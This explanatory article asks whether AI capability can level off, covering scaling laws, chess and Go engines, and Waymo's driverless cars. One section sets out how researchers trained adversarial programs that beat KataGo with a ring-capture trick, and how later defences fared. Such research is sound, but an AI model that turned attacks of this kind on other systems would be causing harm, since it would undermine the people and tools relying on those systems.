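# Whether AI capability can level off at narrow or animal-like levels

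## What it means for AI capability to level off

Many accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control assume that an AI system, once invented, keeps growing more capable until people can no longer stop it. A newcomer to the subject may reasonably ask why an AI could not become as clever as a dog, or learn to drive well, and stop there. Most machines do not improve after they are built. A pocket calculator from 1980, for example, adds no better today than it did then.

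An AI system's capability is what it can do, measured on stated tasks under stated conditions. A plateau is a period in which capability stops rising, or nearly does. One system's capability can stay flat for as long as it is in use while newer systems surpass it every few months, so the answer to whether AI capability can level off depends on whether the question is about a single system or successive systems.

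The opposite assumption, that capability runs away once it reaches a certain point, goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, who imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever (*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, 1965). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good thought it more likely than not that one would be built within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, quotes Good's argument at the start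 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* and notes that many people have since questioned it.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already surpasses every human at all intellectual work, including engineering. A dog-like system or a driving system does not meet that condition. Good expected capability to grow from one machine to the next, with ultraintelligent machines designing all the later ones, so his argument does not require any single machine to become more capable.

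### Why a released model stays as it is

Most current AI systems are built around a model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called parameters or weights. During training, a computer adjusts these numbers step by step until the program's outputs fit the training data. After training, the numbers normally stay fixed while the model is in use. A chatbot may use earlier messages or stored notes, but it reads them as text and its parameters do not change.

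Developers have a practical reason to leave a model unchanged after release. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes the benchmark reports, safety reviews, integration tests, and sometimes approval from an outside body that accumulate after a model file is released. These all refer to the exact numbers in that file, so changing the numbers puts them all in doubt.

So a model does not grow by itself, and more capability has to come from somewhere else. The developer can train a successor, usually with more computing, more data or a better recipe. The operator can spend more computing each time the model is used, for instance by letting it work through a problem at length or try several solutions and keep the best. Or engineers can improve what surrounds the model, such as its search tools, its memory files and the software that checks its work. The last two matter for the question of plateaus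 because an unchanged set of parameters can sit inside a product that does more next year than it does now. (There is a limit to this. Tools and extra time bring out what a model can do with help, and a model that cannot use a tool gains nothing from having it.)

The exception is continual learning, in which a model takes in new information after release by changing some of its parameters, ideally without losing what it already knew. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes current practice as centralized, with the provider updating the model in cycles of weeks to months rather than after each exchange with a user. This is more like releasing a series of slightly changed models than like an animal learning from each day's experience. *In-Cell Learning* instead proposes a way for a released model to update its own weights while the shipped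 file stays unchanged. Of the eight steps in its argument, one rests on a proof, six rest on measurements, and the last remains open. *Learning on the Job* (2026) studies agents (models that act through tools) that learn from feedback in deployment while their weights stay frozen.

### One system, one method, the whole field

AI capability can level off in the sense that a single system stops improving. Released models normally plateau in this way. This is the least interesting sense of leveling off, because it doesn't prevent the same company from releasing a better system later.

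A method can also level off. Suppose developers keep enlarging the same kind of model and training it on the same data, and each enlargement improves it less until the gain is too small to notice. That method would have plateaued, but another might still do better with the same resources. The whole field would level off only if every method in use stalled and nobody could find a replacement. Evidence for this is much harder to find, and forecasters have announced such a plateau for language models too early several times. Loose terms make the arguments worse. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, their review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that differing definitions account for some of the disagreement about when human-level AI will arrive, though people who share definitions and data still disagree substantially.

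AI capability could level off for three reasons. First, some tasks have a ceiling. In chess, for example, no player can do better than perfect play. A ceiling limits every system, however it was built, but only on that task. Second, inputs may run short or cost too much. Training needs chips, electricity, data and money, and a developer who cannot get ten times more of them, or cannot justify the price, has to stop or find a method that needs less. Third, people may decide to stop. One company can halt its own line of systems, but halting the whole field would take a decision that binds everyone able to continue.

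### The scaling law and its floor

The best-measured evidence on how capability responds to inputs comes from scaling laws for language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size or to the amount of data or computing used to train it. Given a stretch of text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its error, called the loss, is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always assigned a probability of 1 to the correct token would have a loss of zero.

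In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion. They found that loss fell smoothly, following a power law, as model size, data or computing grew, and some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%. Returns diminished faster when only the model or only the data grew. Taken literally, their formula lets loss fall towards zero, but they pointed out that the trend has to flatten before then because language is partly unpredictable. For example, no amount of training lets a model know for certain which name will follow "my sister's name is".

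Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, extended the work to images, video and mathematics and put the floor into the formula:

L(C) = L∞ + a·C^(-b)

C is the computing spent on training and L(C) is the resulting loss. L∞ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited computing and data. The second term is the reducible loss, where a sets its size and b sets how fast it shrinks. An invented example with L∞ = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.1 shows how the loss changes with C. The value of b is realistic, since Henighan and colleagues fitted 0.1 for images of 32 by 32 pixels. The last column converts the loss to the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gives to the right token.

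| Computing | Reducible part | Loss | Probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 1.79 | 17% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 22% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 29% |
| unlimited | 0 | 1.00 | 37% |

The first tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by 0.21, and the sixth lowers it by less than 0.07. Each halving of the reducible part takes about a thousand times more computing. Returns diminish from the first step, but this does not amount to a ceiling, because the loss keeps falling in every row and never reaches its floor of 1. In practice, expense would end the progress. If nobody will pay for the next thousandfold increase in computing, this method stops improving while its loss is still well above the floor.

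A better training method can shift the whole curve, as happened within two years. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers to spend most new computing on larger models, so that with ten times the computing, a model would be 5.5 times larger but train on only 1.8 times more data. At the AI laboratory DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the difference to the earlier study's use of the same training schedule for all runs. To test their conclusion, they built Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same amount of computing as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better across a wide range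 of tests and scored 67.5% on a broad exam of academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher. An estimate based only on Gopher-style models would therefore have been too low for what that much computing could achieve.

The episode also weakened an early guess about where the trend might end. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed that their equations contradicted each other at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, and conjectured that language models might reach their best performance there, with a loss near 1.7. They called the numbers highly uncertain. The contradiction arose because data was supposed to grow so slowly, and the new advice to increase it faster removed most of the reason for expecting a contradiction. But by one of Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates, following that advice from one trillion parameters to ten trillion takes about 110 times the computing and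 raises the data needed from 26.5 trillion tokens to 292 trillion.

How well does anyone know the floor? Hoffmann and colleagues gave size and data separate terms,

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and E the floor, which they put at 1.69 and took to be the entropy, or inherent unpredictability, of text. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, read 240 of the data points off a published graph, refitted the formula and got 1.82. The original fitting program had stopped too early. The difference looks small until one asks how much room is left. Putting Chinchilla's own size and data into the two formulas leaves it about 0.23 above the floor on the original fit and about 0.16 on the new one, so the refit removes nearly a third of the remaining room without anyone having trained anything.

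Better fitting does not fully solve this problem. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) constructs a synthetic example in which two curves fit the observed points almost equally well, both within 1% of the best possible fit. When extended to 300 times the observed range, they differ by a factor of 74.6 in the computing needed to reach the same loss. On four real sets of training runs, curves that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit disagreed by factors of 14 to 146. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts worse the further it is extrapolated. Chinchilla's advice on how to balance model size and training data has held up better, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found it robust. But the fitted floors of 1.69 and 1.82 are estimates about large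 models based on small ones, not observed limits.

### Why loss is not capability

Even if we knew the exact floor on loss, we would know little about what a model could do near it. Loss is averaged over every token, and most tokens are easy or trivial. Suppose one token in a 1,000-token text gives the answer to a hard calculation. If a model goes from nearly hopeless to nearly certain on that token, and its loss there drops from 5 to 0.1, the average falls by only about 0.005. That change would be hard to see on a graph, but it would matter a great deal to someone who needed the answer. Kaplan and colleagues also warned that a smooth decline in loss may hide what look like qualitative changes in capability.

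A model's loss can level off while its capability keeps improving. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images, then retrained them to recognise what images showed. As the models grew, the loss on generating flattened towards its floor, but recognition kept improving along its own power law. They concluded that the last small reductions in loss can reflect a good deal of information about what an image means. In other cases, the loss really is near its floor, but this matters little because the task is so limited. Models with about a billion parameters were nearly perfect at predicting images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, which has no practical use.

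A lower loss also does not necessarily bring the skill someone wants, so finding out whether capability has levelled off requires testing capability directly. In the same study's mathematics experiments, larger models did better, but on problems harder than those in training, size gave no advantage beyond what a model's score on the training problems predicted.

### Narrow and animal-level

Narrow and animal-level capability are different. A narrow system is competent in only one domain, such as driving, but it can be far better than any human at that task. An animal-level system matches a specific animal on specific abilities, such as a honeybee's ability to find its way home.

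Animals have a broad range of abilities, so animal-level capability is different from narrow capability. A dog finds its way around, reads people's moods, learns new routines and copes with a house it has never entered. No chess program does any of that, though it can play chess and a dog can't. Since neither is simply more capable than the other, "as clever as a dog" is not a point on a single scale of intelligence. Comparisons between AI and animals, such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun's with a house cat, therefore need a list of abilities before anyone can test them. A system that matched a dog's sense of smell but failed at everything else a dog does would be both narrow and, on that one ability, animal-level.

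## Chess and Go programs, superhuman at one game

In May 1997, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Nearly three decades later, chess engines (programs that choose chess moves) are much stronger than Deep Blue and still improving, but they can still only play chess. They are the clearest example of systems that far surpass people while staying narrow.

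### How the programs choose a move

Deep Blue chose moves by searching through its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on, many moves ahead. It evaluated the position at the end of each line with a hand-tuned formula, then worked backwards, picking the best move for whichever side was to play. A shortcut called alpha-beta search reduced the number of positions it had to examine. If the program had already found a move that kept the game level, and then found that another move let the opponent win a rook for nothing, it could drop the second move without examining the remaining replies. Deep Blue searched about 200 million positions a second.

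AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, replaced the hand-tuned formula with a neural network. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. The program then uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time, more often following lines that the network rates as likely or that have turned out well so far. The search usually picks a better move than the network would alone, and AlphaZero's training depends on that difference. The program plays against itself, and after each batch of games, training moves the network's probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network makes the next search better, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

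AlphaZero was given only the rules and started from random play. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), it reached a superhuman level in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours and beat a world-champion program in each. In chess, it beat Stockfish, a free engine that volunteers develop.

By January 2020 Stockfish's developers had made it considerably stronger than the version that lost. That August they added a small neural network to evaluate positions but kept alpha-beta search. They trained the network for version 18 on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design. On the best hardware, version 18 searches over 500 million positions a second, only about two and a half times as many as Deep Blue. Its developers say it is stronger than any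 human even on old or cheap computers. Most of the improvement since 1997 must therefore have come from evaluating positions more accurately and choosing more effectively which lines to search.

### What the ratings measure

Chess players and engines are rated on the Elo scale, which turns a difference in rating into a prediction. If one player is rated d points above another, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)),

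where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. With d = 400 the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or 0.91, so the stronger player should take about 91 points from 100 games. Only differences matter. Adding 1,000 points to every player would leave all the predictions unchanged, and a rating from a list of engines can't be compared directly with a grandmaster's rating from human tournaments.

Rating gaps between engines shrink when most games end in draws. Suppose a new engine never loses to the old one. If it wins half the games and draws the rest, its average score is 0.75 and the rating formula puts it 191 points ahead. If it wins one game in ten, the lead is 35 points, and if it wins one in fifty, the lead is 7. Two perfect players would have the same rating, and a nearly perfect player would be rated just below them, however much work its last improvement had taken.

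Stockfish's own figures show the effect. Its developers test new versions in pairs of games, with each version playing the same opening once as White and once as Black. Version 16 won up to 12 times as many pairs as it lost against version 15, yet they put the gain at no more than 50 points, an expected score of about 0.57. Thinking time also matters, because a program that can search for longer makes fewer mistakes for a better one to exploit. In the March 2026 list of the Computer Chess Index (2026), version 18 is rated 424 points above version 10, from 2018, in fast games but only 272 points above it in very slow ones. About half of that slow-game gain came in the first two years, up to version 12, and the other half took more than five years.

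Progress on that measure has slowed but hasn't stopped. Stockfish's developers claim a gain of up to 44 points for version 19 over version 18. Nobody has solved chess, so nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play. Frequent draws between two engines could mean that both play almost perfectly, or that neither can exploit a weakness they share.

Go offers a more direct comparison with people, because the weaker player can start with extra stones on the board. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played three games against KataGo, an open-source Go program trained much as AlphaZero was. He started with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because he thought people had no chance in an even game and that three stones would favour him, as Son reported in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He lost the first game and won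 the second by 4.5 points, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026).

Some analysts had thought that a top professional might need a six-stone handicap. Three games are too few to measure the gap precisely, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently on these terms. Human players have also been improving. Park Jung-sang, a commentator and professional player, thought that without ten years of training with AI, humans would have struggled even with three stones.

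### Perfect play in Hex

Researchers can watch a program reach its ceiling only in a game small enough for perfect play to be known. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks of different sizes on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and rated them by playing them against one another. An older program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones could set perfect play at zero on his scale and measure how far below it each snapshot fell.

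Each training run started at random play, improved and then leveled off, in some cases well short of perfect play because the network was too small. The best result across all runs at each level of computing kept rising after the smaller networks had stopped improving. While it was rising, ten times the computing added about 500 Elo points on every board size. Doubling the computing added about 150 points, enough to win roughly two games in three against a program trained with half as much. The curve flattened at zero Elo, where the best programs matched MoHex and more computing could not help because they already made no mistakes.

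Each further 500 points takes ten times as much compute as the last, so returns diminish even though the gains look steady. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the straight line is a power law like the ones for language models. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar patterns in the board games Connect Four and Pentago.

The ceiling moves away quickly as the game grows. Each extra row and column multiplied the computing needed for perfect play by about seven. On a 9×9 board, one consumer graphics card got there in under three hours. If the factor of seven held all the way to 19×19, the size of a Go board, perfect Hex would need about 280 million times as much computing. Jones tested nothing that large, but the arithmetic shows how the same method can run into a ceiling on one board and run out of money long before it on another. (Many tasks, driving among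 them, have no perfect play to reach.)

Jones also varied how much the finished programs searched before each move. More search made the same network stronger, again up to a limit. With ten times as much computing in training, a program could reach the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search. A developer can therefore reach a given strength by doing more computing once, in training, or by leaving the user to do more at every move.

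### Superhuman programs that lose to a simple trick

An Elo rating assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this assumption fails for the Go program KataGo. They trained an attacking program by playing it against a frozen copy of KataGo, using KataGo's network to predict its replies. Their first attacker induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. A simple ban on early passing stopped that attack completely, so they trained another attacker.

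The second attacker lets KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 steps of search per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. With ten million steps, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of the games. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. Yet amateurs who would have no chance against KataGo easily beat the attacker.

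People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. This is strange because Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo at ordinary Go. Other players used the same method against several other leading programs.

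KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues retrained it and it won again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, KataGo went through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and KataGo trained against it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of newly trained attackers.

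| Defence | Search steps per move by the defender | Games the attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
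| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences stopped most of the attacks used in their training and made new ones harder to find. But every defended program lost to some new attacker, usually through another version of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated attack against the December 2023 KataGo, which makes it needlessly give away two stones. This attack won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 search steps. *ResTNet* (2024) presents a network that combines the convolutional and transformer designs, which Tseng and colleagues describe as more robust but still vulnerable.

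KataGo's developer suggested that the convolutional network had learned a local rule for judging whether a group of stones is safe, and that the rule fails on large rings. But the transformer failed too, so the convolutional design is probably not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never explore positions it would avoid. That would also explain why the weakness remained while ratings rose for years. A human beginner can learn the defence from a short explanation, but KataGo trained on many examples and still failed when the shape of the ring changed.

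### The program stays narrow, but the method transfers

None of this growth produced any ability outside the game. An engine's network takes in a chess position and outputs an assessment of it, so training it on another hundred billion positions can't teach it to do anything else. Engines do help make their successors, as Leela's evaluations did for Stockfish, but people still decide how to use that help. A stronger engine is no better at writing chess engines, so the loop Good described, in which machines design better machines, never starts.

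One can object that the training method is more general than the programs it produces. AlphaZero's designers used the same algorithm for three games, and Jones and others later applied it to Hex, Connect Four and Pentago. MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2020, searches using a model of the game that it learns from experience instead of the game's rules, and the same method handled Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games. DeepMind then applied the approach outside games with AlphaTensor (2022), which looked for faster ways to multiply matrices, and AlphaProof (2024), which solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad.

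The objection is correct. Chess engines show that a single system can become superhuman and stay narrow for as long as it runs, but not that AI research will stay narrow, because the people who build one such system can use what they learned to build the next. But the method needs a clear measure of success and an easy way to practise a very large number of times, which a board game provides and much ordinary work doesn't. AlphaZero also had to learn each game separately, starting from random moves, and a network trained on shogi can't play Go well (*Learning to Play*, 2026).

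## Driverless cars and Waymo's record

Driving is harder to practise than chess and has no perfect play to aim for, but it is still a single job, and a car can do it well without being able to do anything else. The best-documented example is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, which sells rides in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers do on the same streets. However, they have also driven into freeway lanes closed for construction, including after the company took steps to prevent it.

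### What a driverless car has to do

Many times a second, the car's software turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of nearby objects with their positions and speeds. It then predicts where other road users will go and plans a path for the car. Prediction and planning depend on each other. For example, a cyclist approaching a double-parked van may wait or swing out into the next lane, depending partly on whether the car behind slows down.

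SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts cars into six levels by how much of the driving they do. At Level 0, the driver does all the driving, and a Level 1 car helps with either steering or speed. A Level 2 car controls both, but the driver has to watch the road at all times. A Level 3 car drives itself in certain conditions and may signal the driver to take over. A Level 4 car never needs a person to take over but only works within stated limits, and a Level 5 car would have no such limits. The levels describe who is responsible for the driving, not how well the car drives, so a Level 2 car may travel on many roads where a Level 4 car doesn't go.

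Waymo runs a Level 4 service, with limits on area, road type and weather. Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, counted 15 metropolitan areas with the service, only five of which had ever had freeway rides. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, counted 13 metropolitan areas. Waymo has offered no freeway rides anywhere since November 2026. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

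Within those limits the service has grown quickly. Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. The company doesn't publish its fleet size by city, but Herger's *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The estimates for all the cities total at least 3,600 cars.

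Tenfold growth in rides comes mostly from running more copies of the same system, so it doesn't mean that capability has grown tenfold. Expanding to a new city is slightly better evidence of progress, because the cars have to handle unfamiliar streets and local habits, but a company can also choose easy cities.

### Bigger models and more driving data

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo tested whether prediction and planning improve with more computing, as language models do. They trained 84 models, with 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on 447,000 hours of driving by Waymo's human safety drivers. Each model receives a simplified record of the last five seconds rather than camera images. The record includes the shape of the road, the state of the traffic lights and the movements of nearby road users. The model then predicts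 the next 11 seconds for eight of those road users at once.

A model makes this prediction much as a language model writes a sentence, by picking one token after another from a fixed vocabulary. Here each token stands for a small movement, and 22 tokens cover 11 seconds of one road user's motion. The training loss works as it does for text.

The researchers set seven computing budgets. Within each one, they trained models of different sizes, giving the larger models fewer examples, and estimated the size with the lowest loss. The best size grew with computing C as C^0.63, and the best number of training examples grew as C^0.44. A developer with ten times the computing should therefore make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. These factors multiply to nearly 12 instead of 10 because the researchers fitted the two exponents separately, with margins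 of 0.08 and 0.06. For language models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, which comes to about 3.2 times each for the same increase in computing.

At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. Most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a great deal of data to get enough examples of the less common manoeuvres. Driving may also need less stored knowledge. A language model has to store facts about history, chemistry and thousands of famous people in its parameters, while a driving model mostly has to locate objects and predict where they will be next. The researchers didn't test either idea, but they note that Henighan and colleagues had found differences in model size of ten to a hundred times between other kinds of data, with language needing the largest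 models.

Small models suit a car, which has to decide within a fraction of a second using its onboard computer. But the need for data is a problem, because people had to drive all 5.6 million miles in the study. To see whether other people's driving could help, the researchers trained models only on the road users around Waymo's car and tested them on the car itself. Ten miles of data on other road users were as useful as two to three miles of demonstration. Waymo's own cars recorded all of that data, though, so footage from elsewhere might be less useful.

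A model can predict well and still drive badly, because when it drives, a small mistake puts the car in a slightly unusual position, and the next decision has to start from there. So the researchers also let the models drive in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, a model generated 128 possible paths and followed one that was close to the others and made reasonable progress. A run failed if the car hit something or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Models trained with more computation failed less often.

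Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving*, a blog post about the study, claims that developers "can begin to know with certainty" that better data and models will improve performance. But in the study, the researchers warn that their budgets span too narrow a range, little more than a factor of a hundred, to establish a law for driving performance. They also tested driving only in simulation. They cite Yao and others (2025), whose largest models began to fit peculiarities of their training data and who cautioned against scaling past a certain point.

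### The floor in Waymo's curve

Each increase in computing in the study reduced the loss somewhat less than a plain power law predicts, and the fit improved when the researchers added a constant for the irreducible loss, as Henighan and colleagues had done. In driving, the irreducible loss would come from the part of people's behaviour that nobody could predict from the scene. For example, a car waiting at a junction may turn left or right, and its last five seconds of movement may not show which.

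Baniodeh and colleagues weren't sure that they had measured this, mainly because of the limited amount of data, the overlap between training examples and the simplified input. They cut the driving into 30-second clips and started a new 16-second example every 1.5 seconds, so neighbouring examples from a clip share 14.5 of their 16 seconds. Their 541 million examples therefore contain far less variety than the same number of non-overlapping examples would.

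The simplified input may matter even more. The models got each nearby vehicle's position, direction, speed and size, but not whether its indicator was flashing. That information would remove much of the uncertainty about the car at the junction. Some of the apparent floor may therefore come from this way of training driving models rather than from driving itself, and a developer could lower it by giving the models more detailed input.

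The study also found that extra computing at the time of use gave each model only limited gains, as with search in Hex. When the researchers had a trained model generate more possible futures, from 8 up to 1,024, before settling on a few, its predictions improved and then began to level off. Beyond that point, a larger model did better with the same amount of computing.

### How Waymo compares with human drivers

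Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers. For its own cars, it counts every crash with a reported injury that happened while the car had no human driver, regardless of fault. US operators have to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, so outsiders can check the list. For human drivers, Waymo takes police crash records and mileage figures from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and calculates how many crashes people would have had over the same distance.

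It then gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more common in dense districts. It also raises the human figure to include injury crashes that never reach the police, which NHTSA estimates are about 32% of the total. After these adjustments, human drivers have 3.90 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, against 0.71 for Waymo, a reduction of 82%. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human figure would be about 2.65 and the reduction about 73%.

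Waymo published three sets of results in 2026, in March, June and September. The first two appeared in separate posts, both titled *From the road* (2026). The number of injury crashes avoided is the company's estimate.

| Driving up to | Million miles | Fewer injury crashes | Injury crashes avoided | Fewer serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 82% | 544 | 92% |
| March 2026 | over 220 | 82% | 707 | 94% |
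| June 2026 | over 270 | 82% | 841 | 95% |

The September post gives the difference between the two crash counts but not the counts themselves. If 841 fewer crashes is an 82% reduction, human drivers would have had about 1,026 crashes (841/0.82) and Waymo's cars had about 185. Because Waymo rounds the percentage, its own count could be from about 178 to 191.

Serious crashes, in which someone dies or is seriously injured, are much rarer. By the same arithmetic, Waymo's cars had about three up to December 2025, where human drivers would have had 38. By March 2026 the cars had driven another 50 million miles and the total was still about three, where human drivers would have had 50. This improved the reduction from 92% to 94%, but one more serious crash would have kept it at 92%.

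All of these figures come from Waymo, and the method behind them comes from papers by its own researchers. One of those papers, which compared the cars with human drivers over the first 7.1 million miles, appeared in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Quartz reports that the research, part of it done with the insurer Swiss Re, has passed peer review. It also reports that critics want more independent studies, and that analysts point to the small number of serious crashes and the cars' restriction to urban roads mapped in advance. Carol Flannagan, a research professor at the University of Michigan's transportation research institute, said in a comment Waymo chose to publish that the consistency across cities supported the conclusions.

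Few of these objections threaten the main finding. Even without the correction for unreported crashes, the cars have about a quarter as many injury crashes as human drivers. However, the comparison covers only city streets, not freeways.

### Why the reduction has stayed at 82%

Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes three times in a row while its cars drove another 100 million miles. This could mean that the cars have stopped getting safer. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) takes the more favourable view that Waymo's advantage isn't shrinking as the service grows.

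The figure is inconclusive because each report covers all the driving since the service began, so a recent change barely affects it. Between March and June 2026, the cars added about 50 million miles. Subtracting the earlier totals from the later ones gives about 30 injury crashes in that time, where human drivers would have had 164. If the cars had crashed a third less often that quarter, the overall reduction would have risen only from 82% to 83%. Because the figures are rounded, the reduction for that quarter alone could have been anywhere from about 77% to 88%.

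The mix of cities also affects the result. The figures below are injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, from Waymo.

| City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 7.47 | 90% |
| Austin | 0.65 | 3.34 | 80% |
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 1.98 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 2.50 | 64% |

Waymo's rate varies much less between cities than the human rate does. If the cars had driven another 50 million miles at the same rates, the overall reduction would have fallen to 79% with all those miles in Los Angeles, or risen to 85% with all of them in San Francisco. The cars would have been equally good at driving in both cases. Expanding into places where people already drive fairly safely can therefore hide an improvement in the cars' driving.

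Another possibility is that Waymo is running out of crashes it can prevent. Up to December 2025, its cars had 10 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 262 human drivers would have had. But they had 57 rear-end injury crashes, nearly half of all their injury crashes, compared with 102 for human drivers. A car waiting at a red light can do little about a driver who hits it from behind, though Waymo's table doesn't show how often its car was the one in front.

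Even so, 82% can't be the ceiling. If the cars had avoided all their injury crashes except the rear-end ones, the reduction would have been about 91%, which would mean half as many crashes. A percentage reduction squeezes later progress into a few points near the top, as chess ratings do when most games end in draws.

The best sign that the cars are still improving comes from a different set of records, the filings that companies make to the California Public Utilities Commission, which counts any contact, however minor. Hubbard (2026) examined them in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the state between July and September 2026, down from 291 in the previous three months, although its cars drove 18% more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the regulator has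 published comparable figures, and collisions per ride fell too. A single quarter doesn't establish a trend, and the return of freeway rides that summer may have helped, since minor bumps are probably rarer on freeways. But the figures don't support the idea that the cars have reached a plateau.

### School buses and closed freeway lanes

Some of Waymo's worst failures don't appear in its crash statistics because nobody was hurt. Drivers in the United States must stop for school buses with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past them. Austin's school district documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more.

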